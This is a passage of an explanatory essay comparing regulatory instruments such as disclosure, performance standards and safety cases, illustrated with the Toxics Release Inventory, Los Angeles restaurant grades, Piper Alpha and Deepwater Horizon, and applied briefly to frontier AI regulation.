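# Safety cases, performance standards and disclosure: how high-risk technologies are regulated and what frontier AI would need

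## What a regulator can require: publication, a passed test, or proof of safety

Safety regulation is the set of binding rules governments use to try to keep dangerous products and activities from harming people. It covers oil platforms, nuclear reactors, airliners and medicines, and legislatures have begun to apply it to the most capable AI models. Some rules only require a company to publish information. Others specify the equipment it must use or the test its product must pass, and the most demanding require it to prove, before it operates, that the risk is acceptably low. The choice among these requirements matters most where accidents are rare and very large, because a regulator cannot wait for accidents and correct the rules afterwards.

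The usual labels for these rules are inconsistent, so the terms need to be defined at the start. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study of pipeline and offshore oil rules by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that people use "performance-based" both for measured limits and for management duties that contain no limit.

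### Six instruments

Disclosure-based regulation requires a company to publish or report information but does not set the level of safety it must reach. A prescriptive rule names the equipment or procedure the company must use. American and Canadian regulators require pipeline operators to run a low-voltage current to their steel pipes, an established way to prevent external corrosion. A performance standard sets a measurable result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. US pipeline rules give a formula for the highest safe operating pressure, and a designer can keep the pipeline within that limit by changing the steel, wall thickness or fabrication method.

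Management-based regulation requires a company to run and document its own system for finding and controlling hazards, and inspectors check that system. American meat plants follow a scheme of this kind called HACCP ("hazard analysis and critical control points"). Each plant identifies the points in its production where it can control contamination, sets its own limit for each point, and records how it responded to any breach.

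Under approval regulation, as with medicines, a company must run required experiments on a product and may not sell it until the regulator has judged them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company writes the argument, and a regulator or an independent reviewer decides whether it is sound.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a firm builds steel tanks that hold compressed gas at up to 40 times atmospheric pressure. A burst tank could kill everyone in the building.

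| Instrument | What the firm files | What the inspector checks | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A yearly public count of leaks, bursts and near misses | Whether the count arrived and matches the firm's logs | The regulator must show that a report is missing or false; nobody has to show that the tank is safe |
| Prescriptive rule | A declaration that every tank has walls of a set thickness and a named relief valve | The walls and the valve | The regulator must show a departure from the rule |
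| Performance standard | A record that the tank held 60 atmospheres for an hour | The record, or a repeat of the test | The firm must show a pass, by any design it likes |
| Management-based rule | A hazard analysis, written procedures, training and maintenance records | Whether the analysis is serious and the staff follow the procedures | The regulator must show that the system is inadequate or that the firm ignores it |
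| Approval | Results of the experiments the regulator asked for | The design of the experiments and the data | The firm must satisfy the regulator before it sells a tank |
| Safety case | An argument that this tank, with this gas in this building, is acceptably safe | Whether the argument holds, and later whether the plant still matches it | The firm must persuade the reviewer; the tank counts as unsafe until it does |

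All six instruments place duties on the firm before any tank bursts, but they differ in whether the regulator has to decide anything before the firm starts up. The regulator has to decide under approval, and under a safety case if a licence depends on one. Under the other instruments, it can often only inspect tanks already in use, so a bad tank stays in use until somebody finds it.

Liability applies later still, when a court or regulator makes the firm pay for harm that has already happened. The firm takes care in advance because it fears the bill. The National Academies committee counts this as regulation too, but says the fear can be too weak, because managers may believe the accident will never come, and because bankruptcy and insurance limit what the firm would lose. The committee considers liability unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

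### The parts of a safety case

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Other industries adopted it after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that a company could follow every design rule without thinking through the safety of the whole system.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In plainer words there is a claim, a chain of reasoning for it, the facts that the reasoning rests on, and the setting in which all this holds. For the gas tank the pieces might look like this:

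- Claim: the chance of a burst in any year is below a stated figure.
- Setting: dry nitrogen at up to 40 atmospheres, indoors, with a yearly inspection.
- Argument: a tank bursts if the pressure rises too far, if corrosion thins the wall, or if a weld cracks. The relief valve prevents excess pressure, inspection catches corrosion in time, and X-rays find bad welds before delivery. No other cause is likely enough to matter.
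- Evidence: valve tests, wall measurements, weld X-rays, and records of past failures in similar tanks.

Writing the argument out like this makes the weak step easy to see. The whole claim depends on the list of causes being complete, which valve tests and X-rays do not show. A folder of test certificates would have hidden this gap. The safety case also holds only for the stated setting, so even a good one does not cover a customer who fills the tank with a corrosive gas.

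Safety engineers expect a safety case to begin with the design and to continue until the owner scraps the system. Feakins and colleagues call the common failure "paper safety", in which a company writes the document at the end to confirm a decision it has already made. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether good safety cases prevent accidents, though practitioners mostly think the method works. Their opinion deserves only modest weight where accidents are rare, because an engineer with a poor safety case will usually see no accident either.

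### How safe is acceptably safe

British law requires risks to be reduced until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether the mine's owner should have made the roof and sides of an underground road secure. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the Court of Appeal's method. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may stop only after showing that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

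Some invented figures show how far this goes beyond ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a second relief valve would cut the chance of a burst from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000, the tank will serve for twenty years, and a burst would do £50 million of harm. The valve then prevents expected harm of

0.00009 × 20 × £50 million = £90,000.

If the measure costs £150,000, a plain comparison of cost and benefit favours leaving it out. Under ALARP, the firm probably has to fit it, because a firm must adopt a measure unless the cost is what HSE calls *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit, and a ratio of five to three hardly looks gross. The firm must also first subtract its own savings from the cost. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers hazardous installations, these savings include lower spending on replacing damaged plant, which reduces the "sacrifice" weighed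 against the benefit. How disproportionate the cost must be in a close case remains unsettled, and HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance.

Even when a firm is accused of a crime, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes it prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 an MP asked the government to put that burden on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused. He gave a sensible reason, recorded in Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof*, that defendants will already have had to consider what precautions were practicable because the duty itself requires it.

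### When each instrument fits

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the standard account of how to choose among types of rule, starts from the same gap in knowledge. A firm plans, acts, and produces outputs, some of which harm other people. Prescriptive rules regulate the firm's actions, performance standards regulate its outputs, and management-based rules regulate its planning. Disclosure can count as an elementary form of management-based rule if its purpose is to make managers notice the harm their own firm does.

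A performance standard works only if the regulator can measure the relevant output accurately at tolerable cost. A prescriptive rule works only if firms are similar and their technology changes slowly. Otherwise, the required equipment will be wrong for many firms and soon out of date. Management-based regulation is for hazards that meet neither condition, such as those at chemical plants. The plants differ enormously, no laboratory test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely, and a careless plant can go for years without an accident, just like a careful one.

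A firm required to write a plan may still write a bad one or fail to follow it. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's incentives with three quantities: C, the cost of planning; M, the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan; and E(M), the value of M the firm expects before planning. Without a requirement, a firm plans only if E(M) is larger than C, and carries out the plan only if M turns out to be positive. In their example, the firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a $1 million saving and expects nothing otherwise, so E(M) is $100,000 and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that.

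If a regulator enforces whatever plans firms choose to draw up, and the analysis has a 10% chance of uncovering a $2 million precaution that benefits only the public, E(M) drops to minus $100,000 and the firm does better not to do the analysis. To prevent this, the regulator has to penalise failure to plan as well as failure to act, and Coglianese and Lazer think most hazards probably need both penalties. A planning duty can be enough by itself where carrying out the plan pays for itself. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans but not to follow them, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

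A harder problem is that the firm knows best where its hidden hazards are, and an inspector is least likely to find those hazards if the firm leaves them out of its plan. The early results of HACCP suggest that this problem is real but does not make such plans useless. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 the hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet *Salmonella* in meat and poultry had fallen by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the fall the plans caused. Such figures also require a hazard common enough to count, and bursting tanks should be too rare for that.

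### Exact rules, broad principles and mixed regimes

Any of these requirements can be worded loosely or exactly. Massachusetts asks for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, while the federal rules on chemical accidents list eight subjects that a plant's operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown. Lawyers call the loose style principle-based regulation and the exact style rule-based regulation. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues that exact rules give certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. For frontier AI, it recommends starting with principles under close supervision, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and moving towards rules as knowledge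 improves. Supervision is important because a duty to be "safe and secure" means little if only the company's own staff can say what it requires.

Real regimes mix these instruments. Besides following the corrosion and pressure rules, US pipeline operators must write their own programme for preventing damage by diggers and ploughs, because that danger depends on what lies above the pipe. The Department of Agriculture adds limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* to its HACCP rules. The distinction between instruments can also be unclear. The National Academies committee points out that a performance limit so strict that only one device can meet it works, for the time being, like an order to buy that device.

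The mix a government can use depends on its inspectors. The committee counted about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 US offshore facilities, which was workable while they went through checklists. Judging a management system takes people who can tell a good risk analysis from a bad one, and the agency had such trouble hiring them that it made operators pay independent auditors instead. British and Norwegian regulators kept relatively large staffs for fewer than 500 installations. A regulator's resources also affect when it reviews plans. Canada approved fish processors' HACCP plans in advance, while the United States checked them afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer attribute this difference to the American agency's lack of resources.

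### Frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. To train one, developers use computers to adjust the model's internal numbers over a vast amount of text and other data. Laws often define which models they cover by training compute, the total amount of calculation this takes, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested training compute as an initial filter, and warned that better data and algorithms can also produce leading models. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. If evaluations measured danger reliably, a performance standard for AI would be possible. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that uniform tests can suit models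 with so many uses. They prefer management-based rules, though they would accept a fixed test for something as narrow as an AI-assisted car brake. Their objection is weaker against a law that covers a handful of developers and a short list of catastrophic harms, but such a law would still need a reliable test.

Statistics from older industries cannot settle which regulatory instruments prevent rare catastrophes, and under what conditions. The National Academies committee found a lack of systematic research on which types of rule work for which problems, and disasters are too rare to provide much data. The main evidence therefore comes from particular regulatory regimes and particular failures.

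## Disclosure on its own: toxic release reports and restaurant grades

In 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic cloud that killed thousands of people living nearby. Many Americans began to worry about the plants in their own towns, and in 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The Act created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of pollution reports and probably the best-known case of regulation by disclosure.

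### The Toxics Release Inventory

A manufacturing plant that handles more than a threshold quantity of a listed toxic chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of it the plant released into the air or water, put into land disposal, recycled, burned for energy or treated. The EPA publishes the figures. No such record existed before this requirement. In 1998 the EPA extended it to several other heavily polluting industries, whose first figures came out in 2000, as Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe.

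The Inventory requires plants to report their releases but does not limit them, though other laws may. Public pressure is supposed to get plants to cut their releases. The EPA therefore does not have to set a safe level for every chemical at every plant, and each plant can choose how much to cut and how.

The pressure could come from several sources. Investors may sell shares in a company with high releases because they expect lawsuits and clean-up bills. Neighbours may complain, and newspapers may name the worst plant in the county. Managers may learn from their own report how much material they buy and then throw away. Legislators can also use the figures to set limits later, and managers who expect this may cut releases early.

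There is decent evidence that outsiders noticed the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when the first figures were published in June 1989, reporting firms' shares did worse than the movement of the whole market would predict, apparently because investors had expected less pollution. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that investors' later reactions varied by industry. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) used data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more press coverage of their emissions. News coverage of the figures for the added industries lowered house prices within half a mile of plants reporting more than 100 tons, but had no clear effect further away.

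A fall in a company's share price does not show that its plants became cleaner. Supporters of the Inventory usually cite the fall in reported releases, which was about 40% between 1988 and 1999. It is hard to say how much of this large fall disclosure caused, because there are no figures from before the Inventory, there is no group of similar plants that did not have to report, and other environmental rules were also in force. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, Bui treats the cause of the reductions as an open question and notes that the earlier literature consisted mainly of studies of share prices. Reported releases can also fall by more than actual releases, because a plant that drops just below the reporting threshold stops reporting and its remaining releases are no longer counted.

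The reports may also be wrong. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. Monitors also pick up chemicals from other sources, so this does not prove that any particular plant lied, but it does mean that the 40% is not a reliable measure of how much pollution fell.

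De Marchi and Hamilton also used a statistical screen called Benford's law. In many large sets of naturally occurring numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up or guess at numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the same kind of screen to reports on lead and reached the more encouraging result in their title. The screen has a serious blind spot, though. If every plant reported exactly half of its true releases, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant leaves the pattern intact. The screen can catch careless or invented figures, but consistent under-reporting needs a measurement that the firm does not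 control.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades are a better test of disclosure because a government inspector, rather than the restaurant, produces the score, and hospitals record at least some of the harm. Los Angeles County had inspected its restaurants for years without showing diners the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later, a county ordinance took effect that gave restaurants a card marked A, B or C to display in the window. An A required a score of at least 90 out of 100.

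In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) combined inspection results, restaurants' revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

Scores might have risen only because inspectors became more lenient. After the cards were introduced, the distribution of scores showed a sharp spike at exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. They therefore turned to hospital admissions, which inspectors cannot adjust. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using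 their full model, they estimated that mandatory cards reduced these admissions by about 20%.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates it identified. Ho and his co-authors had also believed the finding. They were designing a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and wanted to know why their own hospital data looked too noisy to reveal a 20% effect.

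Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades arrived. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Salmonella was falling across the whole region by 1998, whether or not a county had changed its grading policy. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades:

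| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | 20.0 | 16.1 | −19.5% |
| Orange County (no grades) | 20.3 | 12.0 | −40.8% |

The choice of comparison area matters so much because of how the method works. The estimated effect is

(change in Los Angeles) − (change in the comparison area),

and this isolates the grades only if both places would otherwise have followed the same path. Northern California had no outbreak to recover from, so a comparison with the whole state credits the grades with the end of the outbreak. Against the rest of Southern California the effect disappears, since food-related admissions fell by about 17% in both places. When Ho and colleagues ran the original model as though the other Southern Californian counties had introduced grades, it duly reported that their non-existent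 grades had worked.

Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as an extra control. Their model's second flaw was that it gave the comparison area a single trend for these illnesses and food poisoning. Food poisoning was falling there and the other illnesses were rising, so the average was nearly flat and the fall in Los Angeles looked exceptional. With Southern California as the comparison area, the original equation gives a drop of about 24%. Giving each kind of illness its own trend changes the estimate to a rise of about 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

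In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to northern and central California, but accepted that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have made restaurants cleaner in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and the fall began in 1994. They also argued that any such effect should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles, where inspectors needed months to issue the grade cards.

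The re-analysis seems clearly stronger. It doesn't affect the findings on scores and revenue, so the grades probably changed how diners and restaurants behaved, but there is no good evidence from Los Angeles that they reduced illness. The egg producers may have done more for public health by responding to the outbreak with salmonella testing, vaccination and HACCP plans like those of the meat plants.

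Results from New York City are more favourable to grading. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that after the city introduced letter grades in 2010, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. Firestone and Hedberg call this an association, not proof of cause, because the city also changed how often it inspected, raised the risk of fines and offered more training. In a separate analysis, infections fell by 8.8% a year in the city and by 7.5% a year in the surrounding counties, which had not adopted its programme. They suggest that commuters benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city. That is possible, and more likely than a similar effect across all of Southern California, but a regional cause unrelated to grades would produce the same figures.

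### When people use what firms publish

In *Full Disclosure*, which drew heavily on the Los Angeles result, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) argue that publication works when the information becomes part of decisions people already make. People must receive it in time to act on it, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The firm must then notice the change and find it worthwhile to improve. If any of these steps fails, publication does not lead the firm to improve.

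A letter grade in a restaurant window fits this description almost perfectly. In a New York survey that Firestone and Hedberg cite, 81% of adults had seen the grades, and 88% of those considered them when choosing where to eat. Small changes in presentation can also matter. *Digitizing Disclosure*, an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, and that a prominent alert for the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9%.

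The Toxics Release Inventory fits much less well. A resident who looks up the local plant finds how many pounds of a chemical it released, but can't interpret the figure without knowing how poisonous the chemical is. Residents also have no obvious occasion to use the information, because people choose which factory to live beside far less often than they choose a restaurant.

### Disclosure and rare disasters

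Disclosure looks weakest against accidents like the one at Bhopal, which led to the Inventory. The Inventory measures routine pollution, so a plant can report tiny releases every year and still store enough gas to kill a town. It would record another such accident only after the gas had escaped.

Publishing accident records does not solve this, because a clean record is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster each year and a badly run one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The good plant has about a 99.99% chance of a clean record over ten years, and the bad plant has about a 99% chance. The bad plant is a hundred times more dangerous, yet the public could read ten years of honest reports from both and still be almost unable to tell which was which. But if there are a hundred bad plants, the chance that at least one has a disaster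 in those ten years is about 63%.

Food poisoning shows how hard it is to learn from uncommon events. Los Angeles County averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, far more data than any regulator will have on chemical plant explosions. Even so, a few outbreaks account for most admissions, and Ho and colleagues concluded that sound statistical designs lack the power to detect even substantial effects of restaurant grading. Investors also struggle to price a disaster in advance. *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Returns* (Laguna, 2009) examines chemical explosions from 1990 to 2005 and the drop in the responsible firm's shares that followed. Such a drop may frighten other firms, but it happens only after the explosion has harmed people near the plant.

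The people a hazard threatens are often not customers of the business that creates it. A diner who sees a C can eat somewhere else, and the restaurant loses money. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may never have bought anything from it, so they can't take their business elsewhere. They can sell their house, but that mostly passes the danger to the buyer. They can also organise and lobby, but that is slower and usually works by persuading a government to do something stronger than disclosure.

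Disclosure may still be useful here. The arithmetic above concerns disasters, but a firm can also publish warning signs, such as near misses, failed inspections and overdue repairs, which are common enough to compare between plants. A hygiene score is a warning sign, since it describes the kitchen rather than the number of customers who fell ill. But somebody has to know which signs predict the disaster, and somebody other than the firm has to check them. Without such checks, disclosure can put honest firms at a disadvantage, because a firm that publishes its near misses looks worse than one that hides them.

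The better defence of disclosure is that it is a quick and cheap first step. Los Angeles had a working restaurant-grading ordinance two months after a television report. Legislators who disagree about the right limit can still agree that the public should see the numbers, which probably helps to explain why the first frontier AI statutes rely so heavily on publication. The cost is usually modest. New York budgeted $3.2 million for restaurant grading, which raised its food safety programme's budget by roughly 19%, and most of the value of the grades depends on inspections that somebody must pay for.

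Disclosure can also supply the evidence for stricter rules. A regulator cannot write a sensible performance standard without knowing what plants release now, and before the Toxics Release Inventory nobody had a national record. The reports need to be accurate, because errors in them will carry over into any standard based on them. Another EPA database, the National Emissions Inventory, has this problem, according to Oil & Gas Watch, a site that covers pollution from the industry. The EPA uses the database to estimate people's exposure to toxic air and decide where to reduce risk, but the benzene levels it implies do not match those measured by air monitors. A government that plans to follow disclosure with stricter rules should take the power to make its own measurements when it first asks for the reports.

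## Safety cases in Britain: the Piper Alpha platform and the Nimrod aircraft

Britain extended safety cases to its offshore oil industry after a very rare and very deadly accident, the kind that disclosure handles worst. Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a safety valve from one of its pumps for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening another pump stopped, and the night shift, unaware that the valve was missing, started the pump under maintenance. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that light oil had most probably leaked past the plate and exploded. The fire burst the gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms, and 167 people died. Smoke killed most of them, many while they waited in the accommodation block for helicopters that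 could not land.

The platform's system of written permits for handing over unfinished maintenance broke down between the two shifts. A government inspector had visited weeks earlier, but Cullen thought such visits too superficial to test how the operator, Occidental, managed safety. Detailed rules could also direct effort to the wrong place. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, cites a regulation on fire water and argues that concentrating the available water where it mattered would have worked much better.

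Cullen published 106 recommendations on 12 November 1990, and the government immediately accepted them all, according to Barrell (1992). One was to have a single regulator for offshore safety, and HSE took over the job from the Department of Energy, which had also been responsible for encouraging oil production. The first 13 recommendations concern the safety case (Ships and Oil, *SEMS and the Safety Case*). Cullen borrowed the idea from the nuclear industry.

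*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* notes that Cullen asked for both prescriptive rules and broader goals, and that the government did as he asked. Wilkinson worked on the new regime at HSE from 1991, so he knows it well but has some stake in its reputation.

### How the offshore regime works

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations came into force in 1993. The government replaced them in 2005 and again in 2015, but the main steps are much the same.

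An operator planning a new platform tells the regulator about the design while there is still time to change it, and submits a safety case before production starts. The case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and has made the risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), as British law requires. It must also describe a management system that can keep them there. For a gas compressor, for example, the operator has to work out how large a leak could be, how soon detectors would find it, and whether the flames could reach the next pipeline. It also has to show how long the crew could survive indoors. The safety case includes a performance standard for this. Every platform needs a temporary refuge that will withstand fire and smoke for a stated time, and HSE's guidance expects accidents that make the refuge fail within that time to happen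 less than once in 1,000 years.

The operator may not start production until the regulator has accepted the safety case. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) described how specialists question the assumptions behind the company's accident scenarios before the case is accepted. Acceptance means the regulator finds the argument and arrangements adequate. It does not certify that the platform is safe, and legal responsibility stays with the operator. Inspectors then go offshore to compare the platform with its safety case, and an operator that does not follow the safety procedures in its case commits an offence.

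Acceptance meant less in the first round. Every existing installation had an accepted case by November 1995, according to *Deepwater aftermath*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec. But Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* explains that operators did not have time to make all the improvements they needed to reach ALARP. HSE therefore accepted many cases on the basis of planned further work, some of it on hardware and some on the analysis itself. This was probably reasonable, because the alternative was to shut down much of North Sea production. Risktec adds that many early cases were too complicated, relied too heavily on numerical risk estimates and had too little input from the workforce.

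Because the regulator cannot test every valve itself, the operator must also arrange independent verification. The operator lists its "safety-critical elements", meaning equipment that could cause a major accident if it failed or that is meant to prevent or limit one, such as gas detectors, shutdown valves and fire pumps. An independent, competent person reviews the list, examines the equipment and records any reservations. The operator chooses and pays this person, so the check still depends on the regulator's inspectors reading the reservations and asking what the operator did about them.

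An operator must revise its safety case when the platform changes, and a material change needs the regulator's acceptance before it takes effect. The operator must also review the whole case at least every five years, even if nothing obvious has changed. Piper Alpha shows why this is needed. Occidental added gas equipment to a platform designed to produce oil, but the walls between the platform's sections could resist only fire, not an explosion.

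### Whether the accidents stopped

Zotov overstates the safety case regime's success in writing that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and have ceased since the regime began. In March 2012 a well on the Elgin platform began leaking gas, and the leak lasted about seven weeks. Everybody got off safely, but they were lucky that the gas did not ignite.

Even a record with no disasters would be weak evidence that the regime works, as it is for chemical plants. If disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha had happened in British waters once every 25 years on average, and the regime had not changed that rate, the chance of having none in the next 25 years would still be about 37%.

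Leaks are common enough to count, and fires usually start with one. However, HSE started its database of hydrocarbon releases only in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so there are no comparable figures from before Piper Alpha. The Toxics Release Inventory is hard to judge for the same reason. Reported leaks fell over the following two decades, but oil and gas production eventually fell too, and companies ran their own campaigns against leaks.

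Injury figures are not much help either. The HSE series that Wilkinson cites begins in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did. Most injuries to individual workers come from falls, dropped loads and similar accidents, and Wilkinson warns that their frequency does not track the risk of an explosion. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and the best-known critic of safety cases, agrees on this point. In testimony published as MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she said that managers who watch days lost to injury can believe a plant is becoming safer when it is becoming more dangerous.

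Operators also changed their hardware at about the same time. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that after Piper Alpha they checked 400 emergency shutdown valves and moved 150 of them. They also spent more than £250 million installing 57 systems for cutting off pipelines at the seabed; there had previously been only 10. These changes directly address how the Piper Alpha fire grew. It is hard to say which kind of regulation should get the credit. A 1989 regulation had ordered operators to fit emergency valves to their pipelines, which is prescription. But operators used safety assessments to decide where they needed seabed systems, which is close to what a safety case requires.

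The best evidence for the regime concerns what companies learned. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review for HSE by Vectra, a consultancy, which found good support for the view that the regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. In some companies, nobody had previously examined the operation in such a structured way. The review found mixed views on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered only the *perceived* benefits of the regime, so it does not show how many fires the regime prevented. Still, operators probably found and removed some hazards they would otherwise have missed.

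### Deepwater Horizon and the American debate

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in history. The responsible agency, the Minerals Management Service, regulated mainly through detailed rules and also collected the government's oil revenue.

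Hopkins recounts in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that a presidential commission spent much of its report on the defects of this system and recommended that each facility have an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, said that the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times that in the North Sea, even though the North Sea was a harsher place to work. According to Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*, he also cited 79 losses of well control in the Gulf over ten years. That count is more relevant to blowouts than the fatality rate, but without a matching British count it does not show that safety cases would have reduced the number of losses.

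The United States moved only part of the way. The government broke up the Minerals Management Service, and in October 2010 its successor issued two sets of rules. One tightened the requirements for cementing wells and for blowout preventers, the large seabed valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The other required each operator to run a safety and environmental management system, which turned a voluntary industry guideline into law. Under this management-based regulation, the operator must have the system and submit to audits of it, but does not have to persuade the regulator that a particular rig is acceptably safe before drilling. The commission had wanted more. Leveson, who helped write its report, testified that it recommended making such a system a condition of drilling permits.

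In *Lessons from the North Sea*, the American law professor Steinzor (2011) opposed importing the British model at all. She objected first to secrecy. A safety case typically runs to several hundred pages, and only company officials, regulators and sometimes workers' representatives may see all of it. Hazards, a British magazine on workplace safety, quotes her as saying that "secret plans" have no place in American regulation. She also objected to abstract calculations that treat some number of workers' deaths as acceptable. She wanted the government to order companies to install the best available failsafe technology and train workers to use it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* made a similar argument and asked Congress to give regulators more money and put them in an agency whose mission was enforcement.

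The objection about secrecy is a good one, because residents and independent engineers cannot find the weak step in an argument they are not allowed to read. BP's spill plan for the Gulf contained disconnected and wrong telephone numbers, which suggests nobody had checked it carefully. Her objection to accepting deaths is weaker in practice. British regulators have moved away from cost-benefit calculations and now often accept good industry practice as the demonstration of ALARP, which is fairly close to requiring good technology.

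Macondo itself is a problem for her alternative, because the blowout preventer was the failsafe device there and it did not seal the well. Leveson testified that the standard design had become less effective as drilling moved into deeper water. The industry had insisted the design could not be improved, then produced a better one soon after the blowout. That supports Steinzor's view that companies need to be forced to adopt better equipment. It also means a regulator must know enough to notice when the equipment it requires is out of date.

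The shortage of American offshore inspectors, which the National Academies committee also noted, was probably the biggest practical obstacle to a safety case regime. In *NYTimes*, a mailing list discussion for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) counted roughly 100 Norwegian specialists for 105 installations, compared with about 60 American inspectors for 3,500. An agency with so few inspectors could not have challenged many of the safety cases it received.

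### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod shows what happens to a safety case when nobody challenges it. The Royal Air Force had flown this reconnaissance aircraft since 1969. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod numbered XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

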